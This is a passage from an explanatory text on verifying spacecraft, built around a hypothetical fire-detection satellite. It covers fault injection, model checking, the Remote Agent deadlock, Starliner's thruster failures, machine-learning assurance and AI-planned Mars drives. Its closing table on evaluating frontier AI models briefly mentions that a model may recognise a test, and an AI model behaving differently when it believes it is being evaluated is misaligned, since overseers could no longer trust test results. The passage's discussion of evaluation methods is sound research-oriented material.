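$$\binom{100}{2} = \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950, \qquad \binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98}{6} = 161{,}700.$$

Tests on real hardware run in real time. At two hours per case on one test bed, running day and night, the schedule would be:

| Faults together | Cases | Time needed |
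|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 8 days |
| Two | 4,950 | About 14 months |
| Three | 161,700 | About 37 years |

This leaves out the order in which the faults occur and the mission phase. Counting order would double the number of pairs and multiply the triples by six. Phase matters because a dead wheel has different effects during launch, while the spacecraft is taking a picture, and in shadow. With six phases, the triples alone would take more than 220 years.

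Real spacecraft are more complicated than this. *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine* (Benowitz) describes more than 1,000 monitors, which look for signs of trouble, and 39 responses. Two responses running at once can interfere with each other, for example if one turns on a heater while the other is saving power. The 39 responses make 741 possible pairs.

Automation makes it practical to test more cases. *Introduction to complex fault protection software testing* (Johnson, 1998) describes building failure injection into the test beds for the attitude control of Cassini, NASA's probe to Saturn, and testing in phases with separate goals. According to NASA, engineers ran only tens of full system tests of the engine firing that would put Cassini into orbit around Saturn, but more than 3,000 automated tests of how the attitude control's fault protection worked with it. If those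 automated tests had been drawn at random from all possible cases, they would have had a 95% chance of including a problem that affects one case in 1,000, but only a 26% chance of including one that affects one in 10,000.

### Choosing which cases to run

According to NASA's draft, projects have mostly chosen their test cases by engineering judgement, so the quality of the list depends on who drew it up. NASA suggests that the team instead list the mission's activities, then the objectives of each activity, and then select at least one failure that threatens each objective. Covering every objective takes priority over covering every monitor and response, because a project can test them all without learning whether the spacecraft would survive a failure during the most critical part of the flight. When several cases differ only slightly, the team can run one and analyse the differences.

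The usual argument for not testing pairs of independent faults is that two are very unlikely to occur at the same moment. If each of Plover's 100 faults independently has a 1% chance of occurring during the five-year mission, the chance that some two occur within a day of each other is about one in 2,000. But the chance that at least two occur at any time in the mission is about 26%, and nobody can go up and repair the first one. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the pair tests on a second fault in a satellite that already has an old one. Faults with a shared cause, such as two units on one power line, also need testing together.

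Combinatorial testing helps with the satellite's state. Its aim is to cover every pair of settings at least once in as few runs as possible. If Plover can be in sunlight or shadow, on its main or spare computer, and in or out of contact with the ground, there are eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair:

| Run | Lighting | Computer | Ground link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunlight | Main | In contact |
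| 2 | Sunlight | Spare | Out of contact |
| 3 | Shadow | Main | Out of contact |
| 4 | Shadow | Spare | In contact |

The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six runs are enough to cover every pair. Testing every pair can still miss problems that occur only when three settings combine. The four runs above leave out the combination of shadow, the spare computer and no contact, which is probably the one that should worry Plover's team most. The team can add that combination as a fifth run.

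Random testing picks the fault, the moment and the state by chance, so it also tries cases that no engineer would have thought interesting. It needs a fast test bed and pass criteria precise enough for a program to judge the results automatically.

### Searching every state

Even random testing can miss a fault that depends on exact timing. Spacecraft software runs as several tasks that take turns on the processor, and their order can change from one run to the next. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testers don't normally control which one occurs.

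Model checking examines every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. An engineer writes the model and a rule it should always obey, and a tool called a model checker searches for states that break the rule. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. The model has to leave out a lot, because otherwise the number of states would grow beyond what a computer can search.

Fault protection suits this method because its logic consists mostly of modes and conditions. For NASA's soil-moisture satellite SMAP, engineers built a model of the fault protection design, injected faults into it, and checked it against rules. According to No Magic, a maker of modelling software, one rule was that the receiver should be on and the transmitter off during ascent. NASA's draft recommends doing part of the work with formal models like this one and leaving a small number of cases for flight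 hardware. The pressure to use such models is growing. Engineers at JPL describe the current fault protection architecture as "not sustainable" as missions demand more autonomy, and propose a low-cost test environment for new approaches.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test new technology. Operators gave it goals, such as how long to run the engine, and it worked out the commands itself. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component called Livingstone that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. During the flight experiment, the team injected several simulated faults on board, some of which required a new plan (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

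No one could test every case for such a program, because the planner alone had billions of possible inputs and outputs. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) listed how to measure coverage among the questions that testing had raised. The team started from the expected scenarios and varied them. It ran each test on the most readily available test bed whose result should also hold on a better one. The team found most of the problems, 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months, on the quick, simple test beds, and found only minor ones in the final rehearsals with mission control.

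In parallel, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had tried model checking on part of the executive in 1997. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The checking found five errors, four of them serious and all four caused by tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. The program's developers thought testing would probably not have found them.

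Remote Agent took over the spacecraft on a Monday morning. About 20 hours later, with 70% of the objectives complete, the team saw that it had not carried out a command. The executive had stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Two tasks had each been waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which programmers call a deadlock. It came about like this:

1. The first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. None had, so its next step was to pause and wait for one.
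2. Before it paused, the processor switched to the second task, which sent its signal, raised the counter, and began waiting for a reply.
3. The processor switched back. The first task had already done its check, so it paused and missed the signal.
4. Neither task could now wake the other.

The fix is to make the check and the pause a single step that the processor can't interrupt. One of the five errors from 1997 had the same pattern in a different part of the code. But the Ames group was evaluating the method rather than verifying Remote Agent, and the programmers wrote the faulty section after that work had ended, so the model checker never searched it.

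More than 300 hours of system testing on JPL's flight test bed had not produced the deadlock. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, 300 hours without a deadlock are compatible with a rate of about one per 100 hours, which would give a 20-hour run an 18% chance of deadlock. Thousands of earlier runs on various test beds had also been free of deadlocks, so the timing in flight probably differed in some way that mattered.

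The Ames group then tried to find the error without knowing where it was. Some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues, who built a small model and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The result is impressive, but it isn't a pure test of model checking, because members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997. Most of the models also relied on informal simplifications, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that the 1997 model may have left out errors in the code.

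By then, Remote Agent had completed the remaining 30% of its objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. The mission chose not to send up a correction because it judged that the patch had been tested too little and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. One deadlock in 320 hours of ground and flight running suggests a 2% chance of another in six hours, but one in 20 hours of flight alone suggests about 26%. The decision was reasonable either way, because controllers could switch off the whole experiment with a single command, while a bad patch might have caused a new problem.

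### Faults that nobody listed

The 300 cases on Plover's list are ones the engineers thought of, so passing them all does not show that Plover can handle at least 99% of faults. It would show that, with 95% confidence, if the cases were a random sample of everything that can go wrong. NASA considers it nearly certain that a system of even moderate complexity has failure modes that nobody has identified.

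In May 2024, the team behind NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe bound for Jupiter's moon Europa, learned that transistors similar to those on board were failing at lower radiation doses than expected. NASA said the industry had not known about the problem, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Evaluating Europa Clipper's Ability to Withstand Radiation as Launch Nears* (2024). Engineers could have injected the failure of one transistor on a test bed, but they had no reason to inject many failures at once, because the parts had passed the standard qualification. Identical spares would have shared the weakness, as the backup switches did on Genesis. After further testing, NASA judged that the transistors could support the mission and launched the probe that October.

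An injected fault can also be too simple to expose a weakness in the protection. Six months after Curiosity landed on Mars, errors in its flash memory caused several software tasks to hang, and the main computer could no longer shut down to let the batteries recharge. The rover had a watchdog timer that restarts the computer if the software stops resetting it, but part of the software was still running and kept doing so. The rover could have lost power within three to six days, but controllers bypassed the flight software and switched to the second computer within 16 hours of the first error message. A test that froze the whole computer would have shown that the watchdog worked, but would not have exposed this weakness.

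Some catastrophic faults also happen too fast to detect or isolate in time, as NASA acknowledges in its guidance on crewed spacecraft. The only protection against them is to make them less likely, for instance with stronger parts or more margin.

To improve the list of faults, NASA's draft suggests making one person the project's "gremlin", whose job is to think up strange ways for the system to fail. A project can also roughly estimate how many faults are missing by asking two engineers to write separate lists. If one lists 60 faults, the other lists 50, and 40 appear on both, the second engineer found two-thirds of the first one's faults. If that engineer also found two-thirds of all the faults, the total is 50 ÷ (2/3) = 75. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are missing. Two engineers from the same company have probably overlooked many of the same faults, so five is best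 treated as a minimum, and it would be better to get the second list from somebody who has never worked on Plover.

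## Launching with requirements that can only be verified in flight

Some rows of Plover's matrix will still be open when it leaves for the launch site, because the last piece of evidence for them can only be collected in flight. Before launch, the fire service has to decide which open rows it can accept and how much it should already know about each one.

### What ECSS leaves for orbit

Since 2018, ECSS has required the in-orbit stage to cover the minimum set of requirements that a project cannot verify on the ground. The 2009 edition instead began by requiring the supplier to check that launch and the early orbits had caused no degradation, and to repeat the check at intervals and before particular operations. Confirming that a product is intact after launch remains one of the standard's general objectives but is no longer a "shall" statement for this stage, so a customer who wants the check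 should put it in the contract.

The stage must also show that the satellite and the ground station are compatible, and provide operating conditions that cannot be reproduced on the ground fully or at a reasonable cost. A supplier who is over budget could be tempted to use the mention of cost as a reason to postpone a test until after launch. ECSS guards against this by not allowing verification to rely on in-orbit activities alone.

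That rule could apply to the programme as a whole, in which case ground tests of other requirements would satisfy it. Applying it to each requirement separately makes more sense, because a satellite that fails a check in orbit can't come back for repair. For every requirement left open, the customer should expect a prediction made on the ground and a plan for what the operators will do if the measurement differs from it.

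### A prediction on the ground and a measurement in orbit

NTS-2, a US Navy test satellite for what became GPS, carried an atomic clock. Relativity predicted that the clock would run faster in orbit than on the ground by 446.5 parts in 10^12, or about 39 microseconds a day. No laboratory could reproduce the conditions of orbit, and some people doubted that the clock needed a correction. The engineers launched the satellite in 1977 with a correction they could switch on by command. They left it off for about 20 days, measured a difference of 442.5 parts in 10^12, within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on.

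Plover's pointing requirement, PLV-3, needs the same treatment. The bending model's figure of 0.030 degrees is for the end of the mission, when one side is 10 °C warmer than the other. Suppose the difference is only 6 °C while the paint is new, so that the bending should be 0.018 degrees. The other three errors combine to 0.027 degrees, so the total in the first weeks should be

$$\sqrt{0.027^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.032.$$

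The team checks this by photographing landmarks at known positions. Suppose it measures 0.040 degrees, which is within the limit of 0.05 and would close the row if the limit were the only check. If the error above the prediction comes from the structure, the bending is already about 0.030 degrees and will reach about 0.049 when the difference grows to 10 °C. The total would be 0.056 degrees, and Plover would fail. The operators have years to prepare for this, for example by correcting the camera's aim in software, but only if they compare the measurement with the prediction as well as with the requirement.

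### The order of commissioning

Commissioning is the verification and validation that a team does between launch and the start of routine service. Under ECSS, the supplier and customer agree on who does what. A sensible order puts reversible steps and checks of the satellite's health before irreversible steps. Plover can't start this way, because its battery lasts 100 minutes with the array folded and the satellite may not pass over its ground station for hours. The software has to unfold the array before anybody on the ground can check anything.

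If Plover's camera has a cover that opens only once, the order might be:

| Step | Can the team undo it? | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| Unfold the solar array automatically | No | The battery will soon be flat |
| Make contact; compare voltages and temperatures with ground tests | Yes | Reveals damage from the launch |
| Spin each reaction wheel slowly | Yes | A wheel that turns the satellite the wrong way does little harm at low speed |
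| Hold a steady orientation for several days | Yes | Vapour from glue and paint escapes before it can settle on the lens |
| Open the camera cover | No | Pointing now works well enough to keep the camera away from the Sun |
| Photograph landmarks | Yes | Measures the pointing error |
| Take a request from a fire officer and deliver a map | Yes | Uses everything above |

The WIRE telescope's mission ended because its cover came off at the wrong moment. Some missions have almost no control over the order of steps in flight. Curiosity, for example, could not pause its landing for a health check once it had entered the Martian atmosphere. Such missions can run their checks during the cruise, as Huygens did. ECSS includes equipment that is switched on late, such as a lander, in the in-orbit stage, so verification of its requirements can stay open for years.

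### Waivers, deviations and who may sign them

Other rows can't close because the product doesn't comply. In ECSS usage, a deviation is permission, granted before production, to depart from a requirement, and a waiver is permission to use a finished product that doesn't conform. NASA calls the permission a deviation if it is granted before the requirement comes under formal change control, and a waiver if it is granted after.

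A waiver is useful only if a stranger could reconstruct the decision from it. In its fault injection tests, Plover took 31.5 minutes to turn its array to the Sun with one wheel already failed, against the 30 minutes in PLV-6. A waiver might read:

> Waiver 4 covers requirement PLV-6. With one reaction wheel failed, the satellite needs up to 31.5 minutes to turn its array to the Sun, and the limit is 30. If this happens at the end of a pass through the Earth's shadow, the battery can run the satellite for 64 minutes when new, and for 44 minutes after five years if it then holds 80% of its charge. Changing the software would take six weeks of new tests. The waiver applies to this satellite only, and the fire service will review it if a wheel fails. There were no objections.

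The key figure is 44 minutes. The satellite has 32.5 minutes to spare with a new battery but only 12.5 with an old one, and a wheel is more likely to have failed by the time the battery is old. A waiver that quoted only the new battery's margin would therefore understate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the precautions.

The matrix column that traces each requirement to its source shows who can sign a waiver for it. The fire service can waive PLV-6 because it wrote that requirement for its own purposes. It can't on its own waive the mass limit in PLV-1, which comes from the launch contract, or the re-entry limit in PLV-7, which comes from the operating licence.

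Under NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, a risk to people needs more than the responsible manager's formal acceptance. The technical authorities must first agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will take it must consent. Anyone who disagrees strongly enough can start a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and the next level of management decides. A dissent can go up to the NASA administrator. The process does not help an engineer who has concluded that objecting is pointless.

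All of this should reach the flight readiness review, along with the open rows, the accepted test exceptions and any unexplained faults from earlier flights. NASA prepared a safety evaluation for this purpose for its space shuttle flights. The edition for STS-33, a 1989 flight, listed safety risks that had changed, or might have changed, from the level the programme had already accepted. NASA issued it before the readiness review, updated it for another review two days before launch, and completed it after landing. Listing only the changes keeps the document short enough to read, but if managers misunderstood the original risk when they accepted it, the mistake never comes up for discussion.

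### What NASA knew about Starliner's thrusters

Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams left for the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. NASA commissioned an independent investigation of the flight in February 2025 and published the report a year later. The report's technical sections are heavily redacted, so outsiders can check its account of the decisions better than its account of the hardware.

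The main trouble was with the small thrusters on the service module, which steer the spacecraft. NASA had several warnings:

- Tests before Starliner's first flight, in 2019, showed that heat around the thrusters "could exceed qualification limits", as The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reported.
- Ten thrusters failed on that flight, after the clock error described earlier had made the capsule fire them too much, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).
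- Three more failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022.

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the crewed flight, wrote that the inquiries into the two earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained. NASA then accepted the risk of thruster failures on the crewed flight. The investigators concluded that it did so without resolving the heat problem, and that this misrepresented how serious the risk was. Misrepresenting a risk undermines every signature accepting it, including the crew's consent, because people can agree only to the risk described to them.

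The propulsion system had other open issues besides the thrusters. R&D World reported that engineers knew before launch about one of the helium leaks in the system that pressurises the propellant. According to SpaceQ (2026), they found only shortly before launch that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement that it be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after two failures. That flaw dated from early in the design.

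### The gap in the ground tests

As Starliner approached the station, its fault protection shut down five thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward, so it couldn't dock. Controllers and crew got four of the five working again and docked. Seven of the eight helium manifolds on the service module leaked during the mission.

Engineers then fired a thruster on the ground to reproduce the loss of thrust. They succeeded after adding longer and more frequent pulses to come closer to the heat in flight, according to the lead test engineer in Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024). A Teflon seal in the valve had swelled and partly blocked the propellant. The investigators also listed propellant turning to vapour as a probable cause.

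The ground firings came less than two months after launch. An earlier test with the same pattern of pulses might therefore have exposed the problem before anyone flew, although its designers would have had less flight data to work from. The thrusters also sit together in housings that trap heat, so a spare can overheat along with the thruster it is supposed to replace.

Sources disagree on whether manual piloting contributed to the shutdowns. R&D World reported that engineers blamed repeated firing, particularly under manual control in sunlight. The investigators found that manual piloting had not specifically contributed.

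### Bringing the capsule home without its crew

While Starliner stayed docked, NASA could postpone the irreversible step of sending the crew home in it. NASA spent weeks on ground tests and modelling, but engineers still could not determine how much firing would make the thrusters lose power, The Space Review reported in August 2024. The thrusters had to hold the capsule steady while larger engines slowed it for re-entry. NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

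The investigators interviewed 66 people, and many described the meetings behind that decision as dysfunctional. Teams had too little time to study the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one was decisive. Some thought NASA was having to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One said opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA's outside safety panel added that the agency should have declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking, which would have made clear who had the authority to decide.

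The decision to return Starliner without a crew looks sound. It landed safely in September 2024, but a thruster on the crew module, the part that returns to Earth, failed on the way down. According to the report, losing one more thruster on the same axis would have killed a crew. The debate had centred on thrusters in the service module, so resolving it would not have addressed this failure.

### What the investigators concluded

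The investigators named three root causes. NASA's hands-off contract had left it with too little knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing's weak systems engineering had let thrusters operate outside their qualified range. And NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. Isaacman acknowledged that NASA had approved waivers and deviations, and that the gaps in hardware qualification went further than the agency fully understood.

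Schedule pressure also contributed. Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight, which left little time to reopen a qualification test.

NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators knew the outcome, which made the warnings easier to see than they were in 2024. But the warning about heat was on record in 2019, and the later thruster failures should have made it harder to set aside.

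By June 2026, NASA and Boeing had set up a team to review the partial requalification of the propulsion system, and six of the 28 in-flight anomalies were still open, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry no crew. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives its date as January 2027.

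Boeing has changed Starliner's service module to keep the thrusters cooler, and NASA will use the uncrewed Starliner-1 flight to supplement ground evidence by measuring in orbit whether the changes work and collecting data for qualification. Boeing will not finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves until after that flight. On the present plan, the new valves will first fly with astronauts on board, on a mission that Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) put in mid-2028. They will therefore have to be qualified on the ground, using the temperatures that Starliner-1 records. Those temperatures will be a safe guide only if controllers work the thrusters at least as hard on the uncrewed flight as a crew might have to.

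## Verifying machine-learning components under aerospace standards

Everything on Plover so far follows rules that engineers wrote. Suppose the fire service now wants the satellite to decide for itself which infrared pictures show a fire, so that it sends down only those. Nobody can write complete rules for what a fire looks like from orbit. Engineers would instead show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, while a training program adjusted the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers matched the labels. The requirement might read:

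- PLV-10: The onboard detector shall flag at least 95% of fires larger than 0.1 hectares.

(A separate requirement would limit false alarms, because a detector that flagged every picture would meet this one.)

Engineers normally trace each part of a program back to the requirement it serves, but none of the detector's million parameters corresponds to a written requirement. In *Handbook*, a conference talk from the aerospace company Airbus, Brauer (2021) reported that European space projects therefore could not verify AI for critical uses, because the ECSS rules on software quality suited deterministic control algorithms. ECSS, NASA and Europe's aviation regulator have all published guidance since then.

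### What NASA asks of an AI model

A short section of NASA's 2026 handbook on models and simulations (4.5.3) covers AI, mainly AI that predicts how a real system will respond. Plover's team, for example, might train a network on 10,000 runs of the bending model to get answers in milliseconds. NASA warns that such a network takes on all the limitations of the model it copies and adds its own. If the bending model leaves out a slipping joint, the network can match the model to within 0.001 degrees and still be wrong about the satellite. For critical decisions, NASA applies the same credibility assessment to these networks as to any other model.

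The team has to explain where the training data came from and what choices it made in building and training the network. It also has to measure performance on data independent of the training data. NASA considers the data perhaps the most important part of the evidence, and suggests showing that:

- there are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the use requires;
- they include unusual conditions as well as normal ones;
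- the team has looked for coincidental patterns;
- they aren't so clean that the network can't cope with noisy input.

The same advice would help with the fire detector, because if most of the training fires burned in August, the network may have learned to recognise dry grass instead of fire.

NASA puts no numbers on any of this, and says the standard and handbook provide no specific verification techniques beyond a few simple examples. The criterion of "enough data to fit every parameter" is also hard to apply, since many networks that work well have more parameters than training examples. With a commercial model, the team may not be able to see the training data. Even "open" models often have public parameters but private training data, which NASA says may make evaluation difficult or impossible. NASA doesn't forbid using such a model, but it wants the decision maker to know the risk.

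Plover's detector has a further problem, because it doesn't predict anything about Plover's behaviour. NASA says its modelling processes may be less applicable to AI that isn't predicting a real system's response. It calls for suitable criteria for such AI but doesn't list them. NASA's separate software rules cover flight software, but meeting one set of rules doesn't ensure meeting the other.

### Declaring where the network may work

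Aircraft makers have the same difficulty, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on it for longer. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) considers requirements-driven certification unsuitable for systems developed from data. EASA's approach begins with a precise description of the conditions the system is built for. This description is called the operational domain for the whole system and, in finer detail, the operational design domain for the learned part.

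According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, this pair serves as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can show which rule produced an output, so the developer shows that the output occurred inside the declared conditions. Plover's might be:

| Condition | Satellite's operational domain | Detector's operational design domain |
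|---|---|---|
| Land | The fire service's region | Forest, scrub and farmland, but not towns |
| Time | Day and night, all year | Day and night, all year |
| Viewing angle | Up to 40° from vertical | Up to 30° from vertical |
| Cloud | Any | Under 40% of the picture |
| Camera | Any working state | Under 1% dead pixels |

The team declares this domain before it collects data, whereas NASA derives its domain of validation from comparisons with measurements. The detector is ready when the validated region covers the declared domain.

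PLV-10 now needs the words "within its operational design domain", which gives the supplier a reason to define that domain narrowly. A big fire can make its own cloud, so a 40% cloud limit might exempt the detector from the fires that matter most. The fire service should compare the two columns and ask what happens to every picture that falls between them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on moving from assumptions about the whole system to evidence about the network.

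### Checking the learning, then checking the result

EASA calls its replacement for ordinary software assurance "learning assurance". In a passage quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency proposed shifting the effort towards the data and the learning process. It wrote that the main challenge was to guarantee that a network trained on samples would perform adequately "on unseen operational data".

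EASA and the company Daedalean had earlier developed a W-shaped development cycle for machine learning. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and checks up the other. The W adds a second V. In mefby's account, one V covers the data and other material that shape the model, and the other covers its implementation in the real system. ECSS arranges the work similarly. ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, a presentation on the ECSS guidance, goes from data qualification and model development to model testing, then to testing and qualifying the whole system.

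In Plover's matrix, the steps could carry these methods:

| Part | Check | NASA's method | ECSS's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning process | Declared domain fits the fire service's needs | Inspection | Review of design |
| Learning process | Labels on a sample of pictures are correct | Inspection | Inspection |
| Learning process | Pictures cover the whole domain | Analysis | Analysis |
| Learning process | Training followed the approved plan | Inspection | Review of design |
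| Trained network | Detection rate on fires it has never seen | Test | Test |
| Trained network | Same answers, fast enough, on the flight computer | Test | Test |
| Satellite | Right pictures reach the ground | Test | Test |

The project needs evidence about both the process and the network, because good records can't show that the network works, and a flaw in the process can produce a good test score. For example, if the team has ten pictures of each fire and shuffles them all before setting some aside for testing, pictures of the same fires will end up in both the training and test sets. The team should instead set aside all the pictures of certain fires.

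Suppose the detector finds 485 of the 500 fires that the team set aside for testing, or 97%. A detector with a true rate below about 95.4% would do this well less than one time in twenty, so PLV-10 appears to be met. But if all 15 misses were among the 20 fires that burned on winter nights, the detector found only a quarter of those, and nobody could tell from the total.

Testing every combination of conditions separately would be better, but it would take far more data. Three kinds of land, four seasons, day or night, three bands of viewing angle and four of cloud cover give 288 combinations. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 fires without a miss in each combination, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The whole domain would need about 17,000 fires, and some combinations may be so rare that nobody has a picture of them. A practical report would at least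 give the results for each condition and list the combinations with no data.

Flight hardware can change the result too. To save memory, the team might store each parameter on the flight computer in 8 bits instead of 32, which slightly changes the model's answers. If that version finds 478 of the 500 fires, its measured detection rate is 95.6%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. The team has to specify in advance which of those figures must meet the requirement.

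Careful statistics also can't make up for the lack of pictures from Plover's own camera, which hasn't flown. The test pictures come from other satellites or from simulation. Running the network on them tests the network, but as evidence about Plover in orbit it is closer to an argument from similarity. EASA's draft, as mefby describes it, allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to collect real data. Plover could do something similar during commissioning by sending down every picture for three months with the detector's answer, so that people can count the pictures it would have thrown away.

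### Putting conventional software around the network

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for using a trained model inside a "safety cage". There, conventional software checks the model's inputs or outputs and overrides the model when they break a limit.

Plover's cage could send down any picture with a pixel above a fixed temperature, whatever the network concluded, and any picture taken outside the operational design domain. Engineers would write these two rules themselves, so they could verify them in the usual way. They could also inject a fault by fixing the network's answer at "no fire", then check that pictures with hot pixels still reach the ground.

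The cage would catch a large, hot fire that the network missed, but not a small, smouldering one, because if a simple rule could recognise those, the network would be unnecessary.

### A route on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 m two days later, on routes that a generative AI model had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. For the previous 28 years, people had planned rover routes in advance, because radio signals take too long for anyone to steer live from Earth. JPL used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model.

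The model used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It then plotted a path of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

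JPL ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them. The engineers also reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Ground-level pictures that the model hadn't seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to the earlier rover Spirit in 2009.

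In a verification matrix, the simulation counts as analysis. The drivers' review counts as inspection under NASA's categories, or as something close to review of design under ECSS's.

### Checking an output and checking the AI

JPL checked two particular routes. For that purpose, it doesn't much matter whether a person or a neural network drew the routes, as long as the checks are good enough. Verifying the AI would require evidence about routes it hasn't drawn yet, on terrain nobody has chosen, and two successful drives provide almost none.

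Checking each output requires no theory of how the model works, but someone must have time to do it. Perseverance can stay parked during a check, whereas Curiosity's landing system couldn't have waited for anyone to approve its next move. Plover might take 1,000 pictures a day, and the fire service needs a detector because people don't have time to look at them all.

The checks must also be able to detect the model's mistakes. If the model proposes a dangerous route one time in 50 and the checks catch 19 out of 20 of those, one drive in 1,000 is dangerous. This assumes that the model's dangerous routes are no harder to catch than the ones used to test the checks. If a simulation's map is made from the same orbital pictures used to plan the route, the simulation can't reveal a ripple that the pictures don't show. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports whether the digital twin flagged the ripples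 or only the drivers did.

NASA's guidance fits this arrangement rather well. The handbook mostly excludes generative AI tools, but its examples include AI that produces the inputs to a simulation. Here the route was the input, so the digital twin's credibility most needs assessing. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate the method will halve planning time. That saving is safe if it comes from drawing the routes, but much less safe if it comes from reviewing them.

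### What the guidance leaves out

None of the three bodies has finished its work. ECSS's handbook concentrates on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. ECSS (2025), a chart of the whole document series, lists a standard on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. Once that standard is in force, a customer could put it in a contract, which isn't possible with the handbook. ESA has set up a research project to help extend the handbook, with trials on satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and images of the Earth.

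EASA's most recent final concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA (2026) published a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and operations with no person present, and accepted comments until August. By mefby's account, the draft also covers large language models, but allows off-the-shelf ones only under strict limits on how critical their function is. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any job, as outside "what can presently be certified". It is hard to define an operational design domain for a model that accepts any text.

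The concept papers aren't binding. EASA proposed its first rules in November 2025, covering only AI that assists or cooperates with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026, and a second proposal is to adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Learning in flight is a problem for any of these schemes, because tests on a trained network apply only to the parameters it had when tested. If Plover kept adjusting its detector in orbit, the network in use would soon be untested. The fire service could instead retrain a copy on the ground with Plover's own pictures, test it and send it up. That is a design change, so PLV-10 would reopen. The team would also need new test fires each time, because if it tried ten versions on the same 500 fires and kept the one with the best score, part of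 that score would be luck.

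## Sorting the evidence about frontier AI models by verification method

Plover's detector has one job, so the fire service can write a requirement for it and collect fires to test it on. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might be used for many tasks, such as debugging programs and answering medical questions, and nobody has written a full list of its requirements. With each new model, developers instead publish a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests, safeguards and known faults.

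Two cards from September 2026 are good examples: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The main kinds of evidence in such cards, and in the research around them, sort roughly like this:

| Evidence | Closest method | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: questions with known answers | Test | The model may have seen the questions in training |
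| Behavioural evaluation: a tempting situation, repeated many times | Test | The model may recognise the test |
| Red-team exercise: people or programs try to make the model misbehave | Demonstration if one attack works, test if someone counts the attempts | The result depends on the attacker |
| Supervised trial with human participants | Demonstration or test | It measures the people as well as the model |
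| Simulated deployment on past tasks | Test and analysis | Another AI model imitates the surroundings |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Analysis (similarity) | Each new model is a new design |
| Trend across several models | Analysis | The next model lies outside the data |
| Interpretability: measuring activity inside the network | Analysis, with some inspection | There is no drawing to compare it with |
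| Safety case: a structured argument that a use is safe enough | Analysis | It depends on all the other rows |
| Review of training data, code and records | Inspection, or review of design under ECSS | There is too much to read |
| The model's own written reasoning | None | It is the product's account of itself |
| Monitoring after release | None | It belongs to a stage, like checks in orbit |

### Tests of what a model does

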